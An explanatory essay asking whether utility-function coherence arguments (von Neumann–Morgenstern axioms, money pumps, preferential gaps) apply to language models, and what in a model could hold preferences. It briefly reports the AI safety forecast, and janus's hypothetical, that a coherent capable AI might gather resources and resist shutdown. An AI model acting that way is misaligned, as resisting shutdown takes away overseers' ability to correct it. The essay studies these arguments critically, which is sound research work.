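# Do Utility-Function Coherence Arguments Apply to Language Models?

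## What do coherence arguments say, and how does a language model make a choice?

Coherence arguments in decision theory concern agents with inconsistent preferences. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may accept a series of trades that costs it money and gains it nothing. Defenders of the arguments conclude that a rational agent would not have such preferences. Related mathematical results, called representation theorems, show that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called its utility function. Economists and philosophers developed these ideas to study people. Writers on AI safety later used them to predict that a sufficiently capable AI system will stop throwing away things it wants, and so will come to look like a maximiser of expected utility. On this view, such a system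 may well gather resources and resist being shut down.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't fit this description neatly. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a separate step then picks one. The same question can get a different answer the second time. People disagree about whether anything in this process counts as a preference, and the theorems apply only where there are preferences.

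Someone might claim that a utility function can be written down for a model, that the function predicts the model's choices, or that it drives the model's behaviour. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to get than evidence for the last.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The theorems start from a preference relation, a ranking of options. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold.

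If an agent can rank every pair of options on a finite list, and the rankings are consistent with one another, then we can number the options so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two coin tosses, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as a 10 keeps the four options in the same order, but the second toss then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

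The theory uses lotteries to assign outcomes numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of one thing and a 1/4 chance of another. Suppose, as in the encyclopedia's example, that someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. They can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives them some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. These endpoints are arbitrary, since setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and give the same information.

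This procedure assumes that people judge lotteries by their average utility, and it is fair to ask why they should. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by deriving the averaging from four conditions on the preference relation. For any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
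- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle, so nothing is infinitely good or bad.
- Independence: for any probability p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides leaves the ranking alone.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries L and M:

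L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(oₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that L gives outcome oₖ, and EU is the expected utility. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b with a positive, so utility is fixed only up to scale and zero point. It is therefore meaningful to say that the step in utility from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, but not that an outcome has utility 7. Comparing the utilities of two agents, or of two AI models, requires a further assumption about how to line up their scales.

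The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds each outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a lottery to be swapped for its equivalent gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome. The agent doesn't need to calculate u, store it or know that it exists, because u is derived from the agent's preferences.

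The axioms rule out some patterns of choice that do not look foolish. The French economist Maurice Allais published a well-known example in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, the first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 33% chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the 2,500. Set u(0) = 0, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. The first choice then requires 0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500), and the second requires the reverse, so no function u fits both. These people are not choosing at random, and they can give reasons, such as not wanting to risk ending up with nothing when they could have certain money. But their choices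 do not maximise expected utility over those sums of money. Showing that no utility function fits a set of choices is therefore a much weaker result than showing that the choices have no pattern.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used more axioms to derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

### From a theorem to an argument

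So far there is no reason to obey the axioms. The money pump is supposed to supply one.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and ten dollars. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only seven dollars. It preferred each trade to keeping what it had, and nothing prevents it from making the same three trades again.

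Circular preferences can arise from comparisons that each seem reasonable. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an example from 1955 involving a job candidate and a corrupt dean. The candidate can be a full professor on 5,000 dollars, an associate professor on 5,500 or an assistant professor on 6,000. The candidate would take 500 dollars less for one step up in prestige, and so prefers full to associate professor and associate to assistant. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full professor, because the 1,000-dollar difference outweighs the prestige. The dean charges a 20-dollar bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back at the original offer and has lost 60 dollars.

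A Dutch book, the counterpart for beliefs, is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose it money whatever happens.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies the axioms if and only if it can be represented as maximising some expected utility. The theorem involves no trades or losses, and it would be true even if nobody ever satisfied the axioms. A coherence argument adds premises about losses and about what agents will do, and these premises can be false.

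The money pump works only if the agent trades whenever it prefers what is offered and its preferences stay the same from the first trade to the last. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of bad preferences. But an agent that foresees the third trade will refuse the second and keep C, so Gustafsson has to build more elaborate pumps to exploit it.

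Gustafsson concludes from the loss that circular preferences are irrational. The AI safety version of the argument depends instead on an engineering forecast that capable systems will in fact stop having such preferences, whether through training, through self-correction or because their owners get tired of the losses. Critics dispute both claims, and they consider completeness the hardest axiom to defend.

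The literature on beliefs has the same split between a theorem and the assumptions needed to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a theorem about betting quotients, the prices at which someone will buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar. If those prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss. The argument also needs a link between the agent's beliefs and the bets it finds acceptable, and a reason for the agent to care about a loss it could avoid by not betting.

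### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it has a context, meaning all the text so far: the user's question and whatever the model has already generated. From this context the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, in the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives:

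p(t | context) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / T)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would take a guaranteed 5 dollars or gamble on a 10% chance of 100. Suppose a model must answer with a single token, S for the sure money or G for the gamble, with made-up logits of 1 for S, 2 for G and much lower values for every other token. At temperature 1, the gamble has a probability of about 73%. At temperature 0.5 it has 88%, and at temperature 2 it has 62%. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.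 As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the token with the higher logit approaches 100%.

Greedy selection always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Two common variants of sampling first narrow the list, either to the k most probable tokens or to the smallest set whose combined probability reaches some threshold, and then sample from what remains. At temperature 1, with no cuts, sampling follows the model's learned distribution "without modification" (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026).

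Treating the output at temperature zero as the model's real choice, with the noise removed, is defensible only for one-token answers. Temperature acts on each token separately, not on the answer as a whole, so it can change which longer answer is most probable. Suppose a model has to name a holiday destination. It gives a probability of 0.6 to starting with "New" and 0.4 to "Cardiff", and after "New" it gives 0.55 to "York" and 0.45 to "Delhi". At temperature 1, the most probable answer is Cardiff, at 0.40, with New York at 0.33. Greedy selection picks "New" first and ends up with New York. At temperature 0.5, New York also becomes more probable than Cardiff, by 0.41 to 0.31, even though the network and its logits have not changed.

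Researchers who care about this calculate the probabilities position by position. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a paper on how models pick numbers, used the stored logits from a single run of the network to calculate the probability of each answer under 29 selection rules: greedy selection, plus seven temperatures, each with four ways of truncating the list of candidate tokens. These probabilities depend on the rule, so anyone who asks what "the model" chose has to specify which rule was used.

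Researchers usually read a choice off a language model in one of two ways. The first is to compare the probabilities it gives to each answer. Teaching slides from Stanford University illustrate this with the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The second is to ask many times and count the answers. Tak and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, the sure amount, the prize and the odds, and recorded how often the model gambled. Counting is more or less unavoidable when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning, and nobody can add up the probabilities over every possible chain of reasoning.

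In either case the raw result is a frequency or a probability, such as "gambles 73% of the time", but the axioms are about a preference relation, which either holds or does not. Researchers have to choose a rule for converting one into the other, such as a cut-off at 50%, because the theorem does not supply one. Economists have statistical models for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. One of the standard ones, the multinomial logit, has the same form as softmax, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but this does not by itself make a language model's logits utilities.

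### Base models, assistants and agents

"Language model" covers at least three rather different things.

A base model has been trained only by "learning to guess the next word" in a great deal of text, as Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) describe it. Given the question about the 5 dollars, it will continue the text in a way that resembles its training data. It might answer the question or write more quiz questions.

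Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and often with rewards that make high-scoring replies more probable. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, work on improving AI capabilities increasingly focuses on this stage. Post-training can change a model's choices as well as its style. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, both creates and strengthens habits in which numbers models pick. A finding about an assistant's preferences may therefore not hold for its base model, and vice versa.

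An agent, as engineers now use the word, is a program that runs a model in a loop with tools. The model generates a command, such as a web search or a file edit. The program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The model's outputs have effects outside the conversation, and a randomly drawn token early on can change the rest of the run.

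The word "agent" causes some confusion because decision theorists used it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory describes an agent as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. The Vassar slides call language models in general "computational agents". The loop and the label don't settle whether there is an agent in the decision theorist's sense.

### What the theorems take for granted

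The coherence axioms apply only to something that has preferences. With a person, we take that to be the person, but with a language model there are several candidates, including the trained network, the probabilities it produces under a given selection rule, the assistant character portrayed in the text, and the whole loop of model, program and tools. A ranking can belong to one of these and not another. The made-up model above ranks Cardiff over New York at one temperature and New York over Cardiff at another, so if the ranking belongs to anything, it belongs to the network together with its settings.

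The preferences also have to be the same across the choices being compared. Circular preferences are a defect only if one agent has all of them at once, and Gustafsson's decision problems hold the agent's preferences constant throughout. Suppose a model picks A over B in one conversation, B over C in another and C over A in a third, each with a slightly different prompt. The axioms don't settle whether the model has circular preferences or whether the prompts brought out different preferences, each consistent on its own, much as someone who has just eaten answers a question about dinner differently.

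A money pump also requires outcomes in which the agent is worse off. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and the pump works only because the lost dollars appear in that description. When a chatbot answers a question about a hypothetical 5 dollars, no money moves, and the next conversation may start from an empty context with no trace of the loss. An agent that runs a shop with a real bank account can lose money, though the money belongs to the shop's owner.

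## Do the arguments show that any capable agent maximises utility?

Writers on AI safety took up coherence arguments to reason about a future, very capable agent rather than a chatbot, so it makes sense to check the arguments on that agent first. If they prove little about it, they are unlikely to prove more about a language model, which may not be an agent.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which uses the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in at least one thing it cares about and worse off in none. An agent caught in a money pump follows a dominated strategy, because refusing every swap would have left it better off.

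The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, there is some situation in which the agent follows a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, or at least none that humans can spot.
3. Therefore a sufficiently advanced AI will look to humans, at least approximately, like a maximiser of expected utility.

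Yudkowsky holds the conclusion only "by default and barring special cases". He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a machine makes circular choices only in ways too subtle for people to notice, it may still make sense for them to treat it as coherent. Neither premise is about gathering resources or resisting shutdown, so those predictions need a separate argument.

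Most of the essay supports the first premise with examples. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert has 100 million dollars and cares only about saving as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs 100,000 dollars and saves three lives, while a liver transplant for a five-year-old costs a million and saves one. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves 29 fewer lives for the same money. If no such swap would save more lives, then his decisions fit some price per life. He bought the options below it and refused those above it, leaving aside options too big for his budget. Robert may never think of a price, and several may fit. If he accepts everything under 500,000 dollars a life and refuses everything over 600,000, any price in between fits his choices. An observer can therefore use such a price to predict what Robert will buy, without learning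 anything about his thinking.

Another example doesn't assume a single overall aim. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she prefers more apples to fewer, she is worse off, whatever an orange is worth to her. She lost three apples because her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges.

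Probabilities come in through a variant of the Allais choices. Someone prefers a sure million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefers a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. The second choice is just the first with a coin toss in front of it that pays nothing on heads. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that starts at the one-million option. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move it to the five-million option. If the coin lands tails, they would now rather have the sure million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. That is two pennies to leave the switch where it was. (Someone who saw the second payment coming could decline to make the first.)

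Yudkowsky describes the examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and doesn't claim that they are a proof. He says that the real argument, as far as he understands it, is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion rules nothing out. Take any system at all, and write π(h) for what it does after history h, where h is everything that has happened in the world so far. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

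U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function assigns 1 to each twitch at the moment the creature makes it, and 0 to anything else it might have done.

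Ronny Fernandez restates Shah's argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. Nobody in this exchange formally defines "goal-directed", but the twitching creature clearly isn't. Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

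The function U is useless for prediction, since nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do. It also leaves no behaviour that counts as being money-pumped. Grace points out that an airline has not tricked someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has paid twice to end up where they started, which is a loss if outcomes are places, but whole histories also include the holiday they paid for.

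Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, traced the difficulty to how people use the theorem. It concerns preferences between hypothetical options that an agent holds all at one moment, but people apply it to behaviour over time. To do so, they have to decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at an instant, the test is too strict, and the tourist counts as incoherent. The test becomes too lenient if outcomes are whole histories, because any behaviour then counts as coherent, including that of the job candidate who kept bribing the dean.

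An obvious reply is to fix in advance which outcomes matter to the agent, as Yudkowsky's examples all do. Robert cares about lives and not about money, and Alice wants more of each fruit. We could treat a bacterium swimming for food the same way, by assuming that energy matters to it only as a means of surviving and dividing, and then checking whether it wastes any. It might waste a lot, so the claim that it doesn't can be tested. Shah agrees that for a particular system it is often easy to see what the limited resources are, and that the theorems are then informative. He objects to drawing conclusions about an AI from the premise that it is intelligent alone.

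Shah also explains what we gain by fixing the outcomes. With ten outcomes, recording which of each pair an agent would choose takes 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of ten is enough. No table could cover the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers are enough to work out its choice between any two lotteries. A utility function of this sort is a compressed description, and we can use it to predict choices nobody has observed yet, whereas the twitching creature's function needs an entry for every moment of its life.

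The theorem doesn't determine which outcomes get high utilities, though. Shah asks us to imagine an AI that can predict the future perfectly. Because it never faces a lottery, the axioms require only that it rank outcomes consistently. If such an AI would be dangerous, the danger must come from which outcomes it ranks highest.

Shah and Grace disagreed less than their titles suggest. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah said the weak step was from "intelligent" to "has goals at all". He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, an early large language model, could be said to care about anything. But he found it reasonable that a system that does have goals would do better by making them consistent, and Grace's claim of a pressure towards coherence is about such systems.

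Ngo objected in the same discussion that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility. If we infer the utility function from the system's behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. If the function is supposed to be something inside the system, someone has to say what it is. He compared utility to health points, the number that determines when a video game character dies. It is easy to prove things about health points within the game, such as that having more is better, and they are obviously related to health, but real bodies don't contain any. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should use something like health points when deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that this might help with that decision, but said it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. By the same reasoning, a utility function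 could predict an AI's choices fairly well and still be a poor guide to how the AI works or how training would change it.

### Preferences with gaps

None of this addresses the first premise, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that premise outright in *There are no coherence theorems*, which he wrote in 2023 under the name EJT.

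Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the claim that any capable agent maximises utility, and found that none of them proves it. The representation theorems don't involve losses, and Dutch book results constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had cited, comes closest. It applies to policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

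Some of the dispute that followed was about the title. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a reference site, uses the term both for results that link incoherence to dominated strategies and for results that map consistent choices onto a mathematical structure. Theorems of the second kind exist, but Thornley claims that no theorem shows that an agent will lose something if it doesn't maximise expected utility, unless the theorem assumes completeness.

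Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and that a small bonus distinguishes them. Someone choosing between two piles of ten dollar bills is indifferent, so an extra dollar on one pile settles the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to rank them, and an extra dollar with the egg may make no difference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. On his account, an agent doesn't satisfy completeness just because it has to do something when offered two options. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one, but if it goes either way, it may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent.

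The agent strictly prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. No utility function u can represent these preferences. If u assigns neither A nor B a higher number, then u(A) = u(B), and likewise u(A-minus) = u(B). So u(A) = u(A-minus), which contradicts the agent's strict preference for A.

The money pump for completeness, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is meant to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album, and the agent may well accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg. They then offer the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album to that either, so it may accept again. If it does, it ends up with the egg and one dollar less than if it had refused both swaps.

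The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. Thornley therefore proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses anything it likes strictly less than an option it turned down earlier. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album will then keep the album and refuse the egg minus a dollar. It has lost nothing by its own preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Refusing the second swap doesn't go against those preferences either, because it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

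The policy cannot force the agent to act against its preferences in any other case, assuming that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and the agent gave up X for a choice between two worse options. An agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down X.

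John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler policy for agents with gaps: swap only for something strictly better. Thornley points out that this policy fails when later offers are better. The agent refuses to swap the egg for the album, so it never gets the chance to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel each losing step. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it passed up earlier. Thornley's policy violates this principle because the agent's choices depend on what it has turned down. Whether or not rationality requires separability, a forecast about AI would need the premise that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have given up. It is hard to see why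 they would, if remembering those options protects them from losses and has no downside.

### The replies to Thornley

According to a later comment on the post, Yudkowsky answered that he cares whether an agent follows dominated strategies, not whether a utility function can represent it. Someone in the thread also demanded a concrete example of a powerful system that neither follows dominated strategies nor can be represented by a utility function, and objected that without one, Thornley might as well point at a rock, which has no preferences and so can't be exploited. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad comparison because we can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Commenters suggested some candidates, such as a system for which working out a full ranking takes too much effort, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one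 trained in a way that leads it to fall back on a default in unfamiliar situations. These are only sketches, but none sounds far-fetched.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, gave a subtler reply. An agent that follows the policy has gaps in its preferences, but an observer sees only its choices. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar, as if it valued the album more. As it makes more decisions like this, its preferences start to look complete. Thornley conceded that they would have to look complete after a wide enough variety of decisions. But the agent could still choose either the album or the egg plus a dollar, and the gaps might take a very long time to close, or never close. Sami Petersen has since set out a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences, and argued that following it need not make those preferences complete.

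The policy also needed amending. Suppose you turn down one lottery ticket for a better one, and the better one loses. Someone now offers you the first ticket, minus a dollar, for your worthless one. You should accept, but the policy forbids it because the offer is worse than the ticket you turned down. Thornley therefore limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

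The assumption of advance knowledge is harder to defend. One commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, pay a penny to upgrade to B, and pay another to upgrade to A. If it knows the offers in advance, it can foresee these payments and will take A at once. Thornley said he had become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI will do, and that there may be reason after all to expect transitive preferences. He added that the philosopher Adam Bales had considerations on the other side. Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* also concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, although Thornley described Bales's view of money pumps as somewhat different from his own.

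Another commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it drew a utility function at random before the game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and said that it roughly matched a known theorem. Suppose one function assigns 10 to the egg, 9 to the egg minus a dollar and 5 to the album, while another differs only in assigning 15 to the album. An agent that draws the first function keeps the egg, and one that draws the second trades it for the album and keeps that. Neither loses anything. But an agent that drew a new function for every offer could use the second to trade the egg for the album and the first to buy the egg back for a dollar, which both functions rank below simply keeping the egg. So random choice doesn't by itself make an agent exploitable, but drawing a new function for each decision can.

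Some commenters thought this proved little, because an agent with one trivial gap is almost a maximiser of expected utility. Thornley answered that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that such an agent might behave very differently from a maximiser. He seems to be right about the logic, because his agent is a counterexample to the first premise, that every agent whose choices fit no utility function is open to a dominated strategy. Theorems can't establish whether training tends to produce agents like his.

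### The version that can be tested

The arguments still support a conditional claim about outcomes specified in advance. Suppose a system has preferences over those outcomes, can compare any two of them, and keeps the same preferences while receiving offers it did not anticipate. Then circular choices and Allais-style reversals expose it to what it would itself count as losses. A system that reliably avoids such losses will show few of these patterns, and a utility function over the specified outcomes should describe its choices fairly well.

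This is much weaker than what *Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls strong coherence, in which a system chooses actions to maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. A commenter on that post argued that agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the things they care about without becoming maximisers in every respect, because becoming one would mean changing themselves in ways their existing preferences oppose.

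If a language model has preferences, researchers can check the rest of the conditional claim. They can choose a list of outcomes, fit a utility function to some of the model's choices between lotteries over those outcomes, and see whether it predicts the other choices. When the model picks each of two options about equally often, they can add a small bonus to one of them. If the proportions hardly change, the model may have a preferential gap, though a model with noisy choices could look similar. A utility function that passed these tests would describe the model's choices among the listed outcomes. Whether the model would gather resources or resist shutdown would depend on what it ranked highest and on whether the same ranking guided its actions outside the test.

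## What in a language model could have preferences?

Any test of whether a utility function predicts a language model's choices assumes that something in the model makes choices. Some philosophers deny this. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, holds that the chatbot lacks emotions, as well as beliefs and desires of the typical human kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. By contrast, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. If nothing in the model makes choices, its inconsistent answers violate no axiom of preference, because it has no preferences.

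"Language model" can mean the trained network, a single conversation, the character in the text, or a larger system with memory, tools and a task, which makes it hard to judge the objection that language models are not agents. A money pump works only on something that makes choices, stays the same from one choice to the next and can end up worse off. The four things "language model" can mean meet these conditions to different degrees.

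### The network, and why prediction is not pursuit

The trained network is a function from text to probabilities. It is the most stable of the candidates, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are used in every conversation. But it is hard to say what the network chooses, since separate software uses its probabilities to pick each token. It is even harder to say what it could lose, because its weights stay the same even if the chatbot agrees to a ruinous trade.

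The way developers train a base model gives a reason to doubt that its probabilities are preferences, and so that a 70% chance of writing "money" rather than "gamble" shows a mild liking for money. Suppose the training data include many stories in which someone offers the narrator either a sure sum or a gamble, and the narrator takes the money in 70% of them. At the point of choice, the network gives each possible next word a probability p, and training penalises it by −log p for the word that actually follows. If it gives "money" 0.7 and "gamble" 0.3, its average penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.61. If it gives "money" 0.99 and "gamble" 0.01, the average penalty is 1.39. Training therefore pushes the probability of "money" towards 70%, whereas someone who simply wanted the money would take it every time. The network does not receive the money, and the size of the sum matters only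 as evidence about what the narrator will do.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on models trained to predict text, also makes the point that uncertainty isn't supposed to make a utility maximiser act more randomly. The essay adds that the people whose words fill the training data want incompatible things, and that many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, don't correspond to anyone's choice. One can write down a utility function for such data, as for anything, but it would poorly summarise the data and a network that predicts them well.

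If the network instead wanted accurate predictions, janus argues, it would steer towards text that is easy to predict, try to get better at predicting, and resist being shut down. janus sees no reason to expect any of this, because during this kind of training the network only predicts text that already exists. Nobody samples its output and scores what happens next, so training never favours a network for making later text easier to predict.

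This argument is about incentives, and janus assumes that training has produced a network that does what the training objective rewards. That assumption may be false. Much post-training also violates the argument's premise, because developers sample the model's replies and reward some of them.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the opposite mistake of inferring that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it does nothing else. Their survey describes a network that researchers trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered the internal record of one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Training for prediction had produced something like a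 map of the game, although later work suggests that the map is a patchwork of local rules. There is no evidence that the network uses the map to look ahead for a winning line, or that it is trying to win at all.

### A single conversation

A conversation fits the money pump better. Each sampled reply can count as a choice, and the transcript carries over from one choice to the next and can record a loss, such as a balance falling from ten dollars to seven.

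But a conversation may not start with any preferences. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chatbot playing twenty questions. The user asks it to think of an object and then puts yes-or-no questions to it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot generates answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names some object that fits them all. If the user has the software regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. So it had not settled on one at the start. (It could have done so by writing the object down in notes hidden from the user.)

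Preferences could work the same way. Suppose we ask a chatbot to rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam without revealing the ranking, and then ask about pairs. Without ties, six rankings are possible. If it picks Cardiff over Bangkok, three remain. If it then picks Bangkok over Amsterdam, only one is left, and to stay consistent it must pick Cardiff over Amsterdam. In a new conversation, nothing in the text would rule out picking Amsterdam over Cardiff.

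Transitive answers within one conversation are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot had a ranking beforehand. A researcher could check by asking the third question in many new conversations, or by planting answers in the transcript that the chatbot never gave. If the chatbot then defends a planted preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, the consistency comes from the transcript.

A conversation's preferences may also end when the conversation does. A new conversation with the same network starts from a different text and could lead to the opposite ranking. This wouldn't violate the axioms, just as two people can want different holidays without violating them.

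### The character in the text

When a chatbot writes "I'd rather go to Cardiff", the preference most obviously belongs to whoever "I" refers to. The essay *Simulators* separates this character, which it calls a simulacrum, from the network that produces it, which it calls a simulator. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a goal-seeking animal and a rock but don't have the animal's goals. Similarly, a villain in a generated story may want to rule the world, but the network will just as readily continue the story with the villain's defeat. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, AI alignment researchers had tended to treat GPT as a kind of agent, or even as an expected utility maximiser, and *Simulators* gave them another way to think about it.

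Shanahan and colleagues describe what a chatbot does as role play. The chatbot's operator precedes the conversation with text that describes, say, a friendly and knowledgeable assistant, so the likeliest continuation is what such an assistant would say. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't commit to one character in advance. Many characters fit the opening text, and each exchange narrows the range. On their account, the underlying simulator has no preferences, but a character can appear to have them to the extent that the role play is convincing.

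The writer Gwern has suggested that people who spend enough time with GPT come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that this is like describing physics as an agent that cares only about obeying the laws of physics. Gwern's description assumes that there is an agent behind the roles, and janus's essay reports no evidence of one.

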